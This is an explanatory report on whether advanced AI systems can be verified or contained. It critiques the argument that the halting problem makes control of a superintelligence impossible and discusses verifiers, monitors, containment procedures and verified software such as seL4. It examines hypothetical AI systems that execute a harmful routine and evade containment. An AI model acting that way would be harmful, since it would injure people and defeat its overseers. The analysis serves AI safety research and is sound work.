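# Undecidability and cryptographic hardness as objections to verifying AI systems

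## What would it take to verify an AI system?

In computer science, verifying a program means establishing that it has a stated property before anyone relies on it. Engineers do this for some safety-critical software, such as the programs that schedule trains. Many people would like the same assurance about advanced AI systems, for instance that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, whatever the request. Arguments that such assurance is out of reach draw on two bodies of mathematics. Computability theory, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church founded in the 1930s, identifies questions that no algorithm can answer. Cryptography relies on questions that algorithms can answer but, as far as anyone knows, only in an impractical amount of time.

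The AI systems at issue are mostly neural networks. A neural network applies a long series of arithmetic operations to an input, using numbers called weights. A training process, not a programmer, sets the weights, and nobody arranges them to make the network easy to check.

### Verifiers and properties

A verifier is a procedure that takes a description of a system and a property and reports whether the system has the property. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, defines this precisely for computer programs. Its verifier must always finish and report either "true" or "don't know". The paper distinguishes a verifier from an analyser, which receives only the program and must produce a true statement about it. Answering "what does this model do?" requires an analyser, while a verifier has the easier task of checking a statement that somebody else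 supplies.

The properties in question are semantic, which means they depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and not on how its code is written. Two small programs from a textbook chapter, *Universality and uncomputability* (2019), illustrate this. The first doubles a whole number with a single multiplication. The second starts with a total of zero and uses a loop to add 2 as many times as the input number. For inputs of zero or more, they compute the same function, so "The output is never smaller than the input" is true of both, as it would be of any other program with the same outputs. "The program contains a loop" is not a semantic property, because it is true of only the second program.

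Most safety requirements on an AI model are semantic in this sense, because they concern the model's outputs. A claim about a network's internal workings, such as where it stores a certain fact, is not semantic, because two networks could give the same output for every input and still store the fact in different places. Such claims are not necessarily easier to check, and the textbook chapter gives an example of a non-semantic property that is also undecidable.

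A very cautious verifier for the property "the output is never smaller than the input" might approve a program only if its whole code is one multiplication by a whole number of at least 1, and otherwise report "don't know". This verifier is sound, meaning it never approves a system that lacks the property. It is not complete, because a complete verifier approves every system that has the property, and this one does not approve the program with the loop.

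A more permissive verifier might run the program on every input from 0 to 1,000 and approve it if no output falls short. It would approve both doubling programs, but it is unsound because it would also approve a program that returns zero for 1,001 and doubles every other number. Testing an AI model on a list of prompts has the same limitation, since the model could still fail on prompts that are not on the list.

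Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone but hard to achieve together. Cousot and colleagues point out that a verifier that always reports "don't know" is vacuously sound, and one that approves everything is complete.

### The halting problem

The bolder verifier has a second defect. If it receives a program that runs forever on the input 7, it will also run forever and never return an answer. Screening out such programs beforehand would fix this, but it is the classic example of a task that no algorithm can perform.

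A proof about all algorithms requires a definition of an algorithm, and the usual one is Turing's. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads one symbol, writes a symbol in its place, changes state and moves one cell left or right, following a fixed table of rules. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can carry out any program in any ordinary programming language. The Church–Turing thesis is the assumption that it can carry out every procedure that could reasonably be called an algorithm.

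The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop when it runs on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every instance, meaning every pair of program and input. Computer scientists call a yes-no question undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every instance, however long the algorithm runs.

The halting problem is undecidable because no algorithm can answer it correctly for every instance. Some instances are easy. A program without loops always stops, and a verifier can readily check that it has none. Others are beyond anyone's current ability. The textbook chapter describes a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops at the first that is not. It halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been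 unable to settle that conjecture since 1742. The result also depends on there being no time limit. Whether a program halts within a million steps is decidable, because one can run it for a million steps and see whether it stops.

### Finite programs and the cost of checking

The standard model of a program with a built-in limit is the Boolean circuit. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) uses the usual definition, a finite network of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed numbers of input and output bits. Signals pass through the gates once, so a circuit always finishes. It also has finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier with enough time can settle any semantic property of the circuit by trying them all.

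Testing a circuit on every possible input quickly becomes impractical as the input grows, because a circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs. An input of 250 bits, about thirty characters of plain text, has 2²⁵⁰ possible values. That number exceeds the age of the universe counted in Planck times, the smallest unit of time in common use in physics.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, treats an algorithm as practical if it runs in polynomial time and as impractical otherwise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. This report calls such algorithms efficient. The class P contains the yes-no questions that some efficient algorithm answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the distinction with two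 problems. Euclid's method of repeated division can determine whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor in at most 2,000 divisions. Factoring a single 400-digit number by trying possible divisors up to its square root might take about 10²⁰⁰ divisions. Faster factoring methods exist, but nobody has found an efficient one for ordinary computers.

The class NP contains the yes-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take very long to solve, though anyone can see at once whether a finished one is right. For circuits, the typical NP question is whether a given circuit outputs 1 on some input, and if it does, that input is the proof.

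The reverse question is "does this circuit output 0 on every input?" Here a "no" answer has a short proof, which is any input that makes the circuit output 1. Questions whose "no" answers have short, efficiently checkable proofs form the class coNP. Safety requirements usually take this form because they state that a system never does a certain thing, so a single bad output refutes them. When the claim is true, no known type of proof is guaranteed to be short for every circuit.

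Every question in P is also in NP and in coNP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The circuit question is a good test case because it is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every question in NP, and also for every question in coNP by swapping the yes and no answers.

### Hard somewhere or hard almost everywhere

A proof that P and NP differ would establish only worst-case hardness, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on some instance. That instance may be rare and might never come up in practice. Average-case hardness is a much stronger condition, under which every efficient algorithm fails on a large share of the instances drawn from a distribution that can be sampled.

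One NP-complete problem is to decide, given a set of points with lines joining some of them, whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If a coin toss decides whether to join each pair among 100 points, the drawing will contain on average about 61,000 sets of four points that are all joined to one another, and each such set needs four colours. A program that looks for one of these sets and answers "no" when it finds one will be right almost every time, because coin tosses hardly ever produce the drawings that make the problem difficult.

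The second problem is to factor the product of two random 200-digit primes. No known efficient algorithm for ordinary computers can factor more than a negligible share of these products. The choice of distribution matters here too, because half of all random 400-digit numbers are even and so have 2 as a factor.

Impagliazzo explained in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, a survey for a 1995 conference, that cryptography needs problems of the second sort. He named the worlds we might be living in, and the Computational Complexity blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) lists them. In "Heuristica", NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In "Pessiland", they are hard on average, but nobody can produce hard instances together with their solutions. Most of cryptography needs such instances. For example, a person who multiplies two secret primes knows the factors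 that everyone else has to search for. No proof yet excludes either world.

### Four questions for any impossibility claim

"Nobody can verify an AI system" may mean many things, and some of them are theorems while others are false. Four questions separate them:

1. Which systems does the claim cover: all programs, all circuits, or the networks that people actually train?
2. How much computing power does the verifier have?
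3. Does failure mean that the verifier goes wrong on one instance, or on many?
4. May the verifier answer "don't know"?

The toy claim "no verifier can tell whether a system ever outputs a 1" is true if it covers all programs and the verifier must always give a correct yes-or-no answer, though it may take any finite amount of time to do so. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to semantic properties in general.

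If the claim covers only circuits, it is false, because the verifier can try every input. If the verifier is also limited to polynomial time, the claim is true exactly if P and NP differ. Unlike the original claim, which is a theorem, this weaker version is unproven, though few experts doubt it.

If a verifier counts as failing only when it fails on many circuits, assuming P ≠ NP is no longer enough. In Heuristica, the hypothetical world where P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average, an efficient verifier would go wrong only on circuits that hardly anyone comes across. The claim therefore requires a stated distribution of circuits and an assumption of average-case hardness. With both, the result is more troubling than the original theorem, because it concerns finite systems, realistic verifiers and instances that someone can produce at will. But it applies only to the stated distribution,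 and hardness for circuits that a cryptographer samples does not by itself imply hardness for trained networks.

Finally, a verifier could be allowed to answer "don't know". It is then trivial to write one that is efficient and sound. For example, a verifier that checks whether a circuit never outputs 1 could approve the circuit if its last gate is an AND gate with one input fixed at 0, and otherwise answer "don't know". Neither Rice's theorem nor any conjecture about P and NP rules out such a verifier. Cousot and colleagues prove, in their version of Rice's theorem, that no verifier for a non-trivial semantic property of programs in general is both sound and complete. Working verification tools are sound but incomplete, and they do best on programs written to be verified. To show that verification with "don't know" is hopeless, one would have to show that every sound verifier fails to approve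 most of the safe systems that people care about, which is a different and much more demanding claim.

### The two objections

Barak and colleagues described an intuition behind both objections, that the only useful thing one can do with a program is run it. They said that Rice's theorem and the hardness of problems about circuits seem to suggest this, but called the inference highly speculative.

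The objection from undecidability starts from Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that because an advanced AI system would be able to run any program, no algorithm can decide in general whether the system will harm people.

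The objection from cryptographic hardness is that, under unproven assumptions, some finite programs have behaviour that no efficient verifier can detect, even by reading the code. If training can produce such networks, a verifier with realistic computing power may be unable to find out what they will do, although trying every input would in principle reveal it.

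## How does the argument from the halting problem run?

The argument works by reduction. It starts by supposing that some algorithm always answers a given question correctly, then uses that algorithm to solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, the supposed algorithm cannot exist, and the question is undecidable. This method proves Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial semantic property of programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to the question of whether a program will harm people.

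### Why halting is undecidable

Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program halts on that input. Anyone could then write a program, Contrary, that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H reports that it halts, Contrary loops forever; otherwise, Contrary halts immediately.

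When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it halts, and it halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

A program may run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes may be undefined for them. Mathematicians call such a function a partial computable function. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard statement of Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. A property P is a set of partial computable functions, and it is non-trivial if it contains at least one such function but not all of them. The theorem is that for every non-trivial P, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and correctly report whether the program's function belongs to P.

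The property "never outputs 1" shows how the proof works. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program that ignores its own input and has two lines:

1. Run M on x and discard the result.
2. Output 1.

This program outputs 1 if and only if M halts on x. A verifier that could always tell whether a program ever outputs 1 could therefore tell whether M halts on x. The verifier needs only the new program's text, which is quick to write without running the program, even if line 1 would run forever.

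The general proof replaces "output 1" with a program chosen to suit the property:

1. Let P be any non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that a verifier V decides it for every program.
2. Let Loop be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that Loop lacks P. (If Loop has P, carry out the proof for the opposite property, which V also decides once its two answers trade places.)
3. Since P is non-trivial, some program has it. Call that program G.
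4. Take any program M and any input x. Write a program N that, on input y, first runs M on x and discards the result, then runs G on y and returns G's output.
5. If M halts on x, N computes the same function as G. P depends only on the function, so N has P.
6. If M does not halt on x, N never gets as far as running G. It computes the same function as Loop, so N lacks P.
7. V's verdict on N therefore settles whether M halts on x. This works for every M and every x, so V would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

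Steps 5 and 6 depend on P being semantic. N's code differs from the code of both G and Loop, so N is only guaranteed to share a property with the machine it behaves like if that property ignores differences in code. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of "this machine's description has at most 100 states", which is non-trivial because some machines satisfy it and others do not, but which can be decided by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues omit the requirement that the property be semantic when they write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. This mistake does not affect their main result, which they prove directly from the halting problem.

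### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that R will harm humans on input D, and otherwise lets it act. They split this task between two procedures. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D will harm humans and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the result is "true" and allows it if "false".

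To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I for it:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), an explicit routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm is the two-line program from the previous proof, with "harm humans" in place of "output 1". Line 1 cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly if T halts on I. If Harm gave a correct answer for every program and input, it would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This proves the paper's Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

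Alfonseca and colleagues also write that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the program in isolation from the world. The proof does not use this claim, and it is not true of verifiers in general. An engineer can often see from a program's code, without simulating it, that the program has no access to anything dangerous. Theorem 1 is stronger than an argument about simulation because it rules out every algorithm that is correct for all programs, whatever its method.

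### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 is sound, but it concerns a procedure that must handle every possible program, and it does not refer to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to AI by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which is a single machine that can run any other Turing machine from its description. They also assume that D includes every input that a universal machine can run, and that the language of R contains at least one explicit operation HarmHumans(). They then derive the corollary that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

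The argument depends mostly on this assumption. The proof requires a machine that actually runs whatever T it receives and then runs the harmful routine, not just one that can simulate any Turing machine. Alfonseca and colleagues support the assumption with Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is effectively a universal machine. But an accountant who could work through any program by hand would not have to carry out the last line of HaltHarm. Whether she would refuse depends on her, and answering that question doesn't require knowing whether T halts.

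The argument applies to a machine that executes every program in its input. Such a machine would be unsafe for a simpler reason, since anyone could give it HarmHumans() on its own. Designers could instead build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*.

### What a cautious verifier could do

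Every program in the proof of Theorem 1 contains an explicit call to HarmHumans(). A verifier could search the code for that call and report "don't know" whenever it finds one. It would never approve a harmful instance of HaltHarm, but it would also fail to approve the harmless ones, in which T runs forever and the program never reaches the call. Nobody seems likely to lose anything if those programs are never run.

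This search would not be sound for programs in general, because a programmer could build the harmful routine from innocent-looking parts. A sound verifier would have to approve only programs it can prove harmless. It would inevitably reject some harmless programs, and Theorem 1 does not show whether these would be useful programs or contrived examples like HaltHarm.

By definition, Control must allow a run if and only if the run is harmless, so it cannot err on the side of caution. The "only if" requires soundness, which a procedure could achieve by disabling everything. The "if" requires completeness, meaning that Control must permit every harmless run, including those nobody can show to be harmless. Without the completeness requirement, the contradiction disappears. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that the most secure containment could make the AI useless, which is a reason to want something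 like completeness. But a useful AI needs permission only for enough harmless runs to do its work, which is far fewer than all of them.

A monitor could permit every harmless run of HaltHarm without predicting anything, by letting T run for as long as it takes and interrupting the program if it reaches HarmHumans(). Researchers now cite the theorem as a limit on monitoring. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes it to show that no algorithm can always tell, while a sufficiently expressive system is running, whether its next action will be harmful. In HaltHarm, however, the harmful action is obvious once the program reaches it, and the undecidable question is whether the program ever will. Großmann's reading fits actions whose harm depends on what some arbitrary program does afterwards, such as sending a program to a computer that nobody can switch off.

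### What the authors concede

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge much of this gap between their theorem and practice. In a glossary in their 2021 paper, they note that Turing's result does not rule out predicting some programs. They also compare containment to verifying source code, another incomputable problem on which researchers have made progress by accepting approximate solutions. They write that deciding whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have an arbitrarily small but still positive error rate.

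The 2016 preprint by Alfonseca and colleagues already had the theorem, the assumption and the corollary, but not this passage on approximation. In 2021 they also changed the abstract to say that "total containment", rather than "such containment", is impossible in principle, which is closer to what they prove.

Even the revised concession is a little too pessimistic. An error rate is unavoidable only if the verifier must always answer "harmful" or "harmless". A sound verifier that may also answer "don't know" never approves a harmful program.

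Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that they are safe. Nobody can prove, for example, that opening a smartphone application will not set off a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes, but we are confident, for practical purposes, that we are not in one of the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and mention that modern machine learning makes it harder to form assumptions about what a system will eventually do. They also state that computability theory cannot settle whether it would be justified. Their doubt may well be reasonable, but it rests on the nature of machine learning and not on the halting problem.

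### Why they expect restricted programs not to help

The usual response to undecidability is to verify a narrower class of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that formal verification does this successfully in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They argue that it cannot help with superintelligence, because superintelligent machines would run programs written in Turing-complete languages, which can express any algorithm, and would use powerful sensors to take the state of the world as input. They think machines need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They also compare these machines to busy beavers, tiny Turing machines whose behaviour researchers have been unable to analyse for decades.

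The point about languages is weak, because a verifier can easily approve a program that doubles a number, whichever Turing-complete language it is written in. Verification depends on the program the developers write, not on what else they could have written in that language.

The point about inputs is more serious. A train scheduler receives data in a known format about a known network, and engineers can write down what it must never do. For a machine that takes in the state of the world, somebody would have to describe the world precisely enough to say which outputs cause harm. That obstacle is real and would remain even if every program were guaranteed to halt. But it is a difficulty in defining harm, whereas Theorem 1 assumes a definition and shows that deciding whether a program causes harm would still be impossible in general.

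Alfonseca and colleagues judge, but do not prove, that useful work on epidemics or climate change requires programs that resist verification. How widely their conclusion applies depends on this judgement, because if enough useful systems could pass a cautious verifier, it would matter much less that no verifier could judge all the others.

### Yampolskiy on unverifiability

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, bases the claim that AI is unverifiable mainly on an infinite regress rather than on computability theory. A proof can be trusted only as much as whoever or whatever checked it. That checker could be faulty, so it needs its own checker, and so on without end. The paper mentions Rice's theorem only in a list of further obstacles, alongside hardware failures and extremely long proofs.

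Yampolskiy applies the regress to AI by arguing that an AI can itself serve as a verifier, and that since verifiers cannot be verified with complete certainty, neither can AI. He accepts that the argument, if sound, applies equally to every mathematical theorem and every piece of software. He concludes that people can have only probabilistic confidence in any of them, and that probabilistic verification should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". Almost anyone who wants AI systems verified would be satisfied with one they could trust as firmly as they trust a well-checked theorem.

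He also claims, more specifically about AI, that capability trades off against control, so a more generally intelligent agent is less likely to be predictable or verifiable. He proposes this by analogy with pairs such as position and momentum in quantum mechanics, and does not derive it. His paper comes closest to the argument from the halting problem when it quotes David Jilk, who wrote in 2016 that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to any determinate set of rules. The words "general" and "absolutely" matter for the same reasons as in Theorem 1.

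### The press in 2021

The journal article appeared in January 2021 and received wide coverage that left out most of its qualifications. The Max Planck Society's press release for the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that control would be "fundamentally impossible". It explains that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would produce harm, but omits the paper's remarks on approximate solutions and on smartphones. The Next Web soon followed with *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021). ScienceAlert, a science news site, asked whether humans could control a superintelligence and answered "Almost definitely not".

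In the press release, co-author Iyad Rahwan said that if a containment algorithm gave no answer, observers would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI, which in his view makes it unusable. Operators could solve this particular problem with a time limit, refusing any run that the algorithm has not approved within, say, an hour. They would sometimes block a harmless program, which the paper's definition of Control forbids but most operators would probably accept.

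ScienceAlert gave an explanation that differs from the paper's argument. It said that controlling a superintelligence would require simulating it, and that people cannot simulate what they cannot comprehend. But nobody knows whether the short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture halts, even though that program is easy to comprehend and simulate.

Alfonseca went further than the paper. Synced (2021), an AI news site, reported his belief that it will also be impossible to fully control artificial general intelligence, meaning agents about as intelligent as people across a wide range of fields. Theorem 1 supports this claim as well as it supports the one about superintelligence, because the proof doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to the software on a phone.

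### Recent restatements

Researchers have revived the argument several times since, usually replacing harm with another property. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to have proved mathematically that misalignment, meaning a failure to act in line with human values, is inevitable. They recommend that society rely on many competing AI agents instead of aligning each one perfectly. Their experiments, ten staged debates among language models, measure how readily the models change their stated opinions and do not test the proof.

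The proof is in their *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that simulates a Turing machine M on an input x as part of its internal processing. The agent's outputs settle on a constant value if M halts and keep changing if it does not. Anyone who could decide whether the outputs settle could therefore decide whether M halts. Up to this point the proof is a correct reduction, with "the outputs settle" where Alfonseca and colleagues have "the program harms humans".

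They then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent" (any agent built on a large language model), which does not follow. The reduction shows that no procedure works for all agents, including those deliberately tied to a Turing machine, but it gives no information about an agent that nobody has built that way. The property is also wrong for their purpose, because an agent could settle firmly on harmful answers or vary its harmless answers forever.

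A proof that alignment is undecidable for a class of agents also undermines the conclusion that misalignment is inevitable, because it implies that some agents in the class are aligned. A question is undecidable over a class of systems only if the answer is "yes" for some of them and "no" for others. If every agent in the class were misaligned, a verifier that always reported "misaligned" would always be right, and the question would be decidable.

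In an earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), the same group argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. They inferred that a sufficiently general AI will encounter such statements, fall back on rules of thumb, and behave unpredictably. But a program can encounter unprovable statements and still behave predictably, for example if it always stops after a minute without a proof and reports that it found none.

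*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a more careful conclusion using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. It argues that interactions which comply with a safety policy can have arbitrarily high complexity, and that no fixed formal verifier can certify all of them. This result limits completeness, but leaves open how many compliant interactions of practical interest a sound verifier could certify. Großmann similarly cautions that a group of recent hardness results for alignment are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to verify. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to arbitrary AI models. They conclude that developers should build the guarantee into the architecture from the start,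 which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Alfonseca and colleagues draw.

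## Does undecidability rule out verifying one particular network?

The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues and its later variants concern a verifier that must judge every program correctly. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a verdict on only one program. Undecidability does not rule out such a verdict. For a single pass through a fixed network, a procedure exists that is certain to reach one, but it would take far too long.

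### The order of the quantifiers

Rice's theorem shows that, for any non-trivial semantic property, every verifier fails on some program. That program can differ from one verifier to another, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child. The theorem therefore does not imply that there is a single program on which every verifier fails.

For any single program, some verifier gives the right answer. If the program has the property, a verifier that approves every program is right about it, and if it lacks the property, a verifier that rejects every program is right about it. These verifiers are useless, because nobody could tell which one was right, but they show that "undecidable" is the wrong word for a single program. The term describes a question with infinitely many instances. For one program, it makes more sense to ask whether anyone can find a proof that it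 has the property.

Even the program Contrary, from the proof that halting is undecidable, is easy to judge. The halting checker H gets it wrong, but anyone can run H on Contrary and conclude that Contrary will do the opposite of what H reports. An improved checker could include this step and judge Contrary correctly, but it would fail on a new program built from the improved checker in the same way.

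### The analogy with Pythagoras' theorem

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made the point about quantifiers in a reply in February 2021, a few weeks after the press coverage. It objected that the argument seems to make all programs unpredictable, including one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It also drew an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

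The logic is right, but Pythagoras' theorem is a favourable example because we already have a proof of it. Goldbach's conjecture fits the analogy equally well. The lack of a general procedure does not make it unprovable either, but nobody has proved it. So the analogy does not show whether "this model never helps anyone build a weapon" is more like Pythagoras' theorem or Goldbach's conjecture.

In its reply, CSER concedes that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, since complex programs can have unintended consequences, and it calls this a great potential source of risk.

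### One pass through a network

Neural networks allow a stronger reply. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One pass through the network turns a sequence of tokens into a score for each token that could come next. The pass is a fixed list of arithmetic operations, so it always halts. The model also has a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Because the computer stores every number with a fixed number of bits, each output is a finite string that a program can inspect.

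As with a Boolean circuit, a verifier can therefore try every input and check each output. It always finishes, and it is sound and complete. It works for every network of this kind, so the order of the quantifiers no longer matters. Rice's theorem does not apply, because its proof needs a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine for as long as that machine takes, and a single pass through the network cannot do that.

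This method requires someone to write a check on the outputs, which is hard for a property like "harmless". It also requires hardware that carries out the operations in a fixed order, since rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. A complete answer takes many passes, one for each new token, but the method still works if the answer has a maximum length. It does not cover an agent that keeps running, with memory and tools.

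The drawback, as with circuits, is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 inputs of one token, 50,000² of two tokens, and 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, of 1,000 tokens. The table shows how long a verifier would need if it could run a million passes a second.

| Tokens in the input | Possible inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
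| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | about 10⁴⁶⁸⁵ years |

A thousand tokens is only a page or two of English. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰) were a computer of this speed, the computation in the last row would still take about 10⁴⁶⁰⁵ years. So the problem is computable, but the computation would take far too long to carry out.

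The computation needed to enumerate every input is also only an upper limit on what verification requires. One line of algebra shows that doubling a non-negative number never makes it smaller, and this covers infinitely many inputs. Some networks may allow similar shortcuts. Verifying networks is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that works for every network is unlikely, but a developer only needs a method that works for the network being verified.

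### Software with a proof

Programmers have found such shortcuts for some substantial programs, including seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) describes a proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires. The original proof took 11 person-years and used 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

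*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives slightly different figures for 2009, with 7,500 of 8,700 lines verified. It puts the whole project, including design and new tools, at about 25 person-years. Testing and early student projects found 16 bugs in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification found 144 more.

The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that the boot code is correct, and it covers only single-core configurations. Heiser notes that nobody can prove that a specification has every property its users expect, because those expectations are informal. But his group has proved that the kernel can enforce precise definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Engineers have used seL4 to protect autonomous aircraft, and the carmaker NIO has put it in electric cars.

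seL4 is an especially good test of the argument from the halting problem, because a kernel's job is to run other people's programs. Alfonseca and colleagues inferred that a machine able to run any program cannot be verified. The programs that run on seL4 can be arbitrary, and nobody has to predict whether they halt. The kernel limits which memory and which communication channels each of them can use, and the proof concerns those limits. It doesn't follow that the programs are harmless within the limits, but it does follow that a system can run arbitrary programs and still have important properties that people can prove.

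CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a processor, is another verified program. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy proves that whenever CompCert produces a translation, the translation behaves as the source program prescribes, as long as the source program performs no undefined operation. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, but the proof covers all the infinitely many programs that CompCert can translate, because it follows the reasons each step of the translation works.

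Developing CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The compiler itself accounts for 14% of those lines and the correctness proof for 76%, or more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. AbsInt, which sells the compiler, gives later totals of 100,000 lines and six person-years in *The structure of CompCert*. Blazy (2024), in *Verified compilation*, reports that companies use CompCert for emergency power generators and for navigation algorithms in flight control.

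Leroy wrote the verified parts of the CompCert compiler in Coq's own programming language. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* points out that every program Coq accepts is certain to halt. Such a language cannot express every algorithm, but it was enough for a realistic compiler. This counts against the view of Alfonseca and colleagues that hard, useful work requires a language that can express every algorithm.

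The compiler also has to assign a program's variables to the processor's few fast storage slots. This amounts to colouring a graph, which is NP-hard. Leroy verified a simple checker that inspects each colouring, rather than the code that searches for one, and CompCert stops with an error if the check fails. The search can therefore use any method, including one nobody understands, without making the compiler unsound.

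### The five-state busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their case with a harder example. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run before it halts. Some machines with n states and two symbols halt when started on a tape full of zeros, and others run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any that halts. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, since a machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop.

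When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper in 2021, the exact answers were known only for machines with fewer than five states. The record for five-state machines, 47,176,870 steps, had stood since 1989. About 40 other five-state machines appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Since AI systems are far more complicated than these machines, Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that deciding whether a superintelligent machine can harm people would be even harder.

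The five-state case is now settled. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Coq proof, released in spring 2024, that the 1989 machine is the winner. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most are duplicates or differ only in instructions they never reach, which left 181,385,789 to examine. An online collaboration wrote programs called deciders, each of which classifies a machine as halting, never halting or unresolved.

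Most of the deciders prove that a machine runs forever without tracing its exact path. They look for a set of configurations, meaning combinations of state, head position and tape contents, that satisfies three conditions:

1. The set contains the machine's starting configuration.
2. No step leads from a configuration inside the set to one outside it.
3. The machine does not halt in any configuration in the set.

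A machine with such a set never halts. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, so it is often much easier to describe than the machine's real behaviour. If a decider finds no suitable set, other methods are needed for that machine.

No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq. The collaboration handled every machine of this size, even though no algorithm can handle machines of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that the question may be decidable for any given n, but that the complexity of the algorithm has to grow without bound as n increases.

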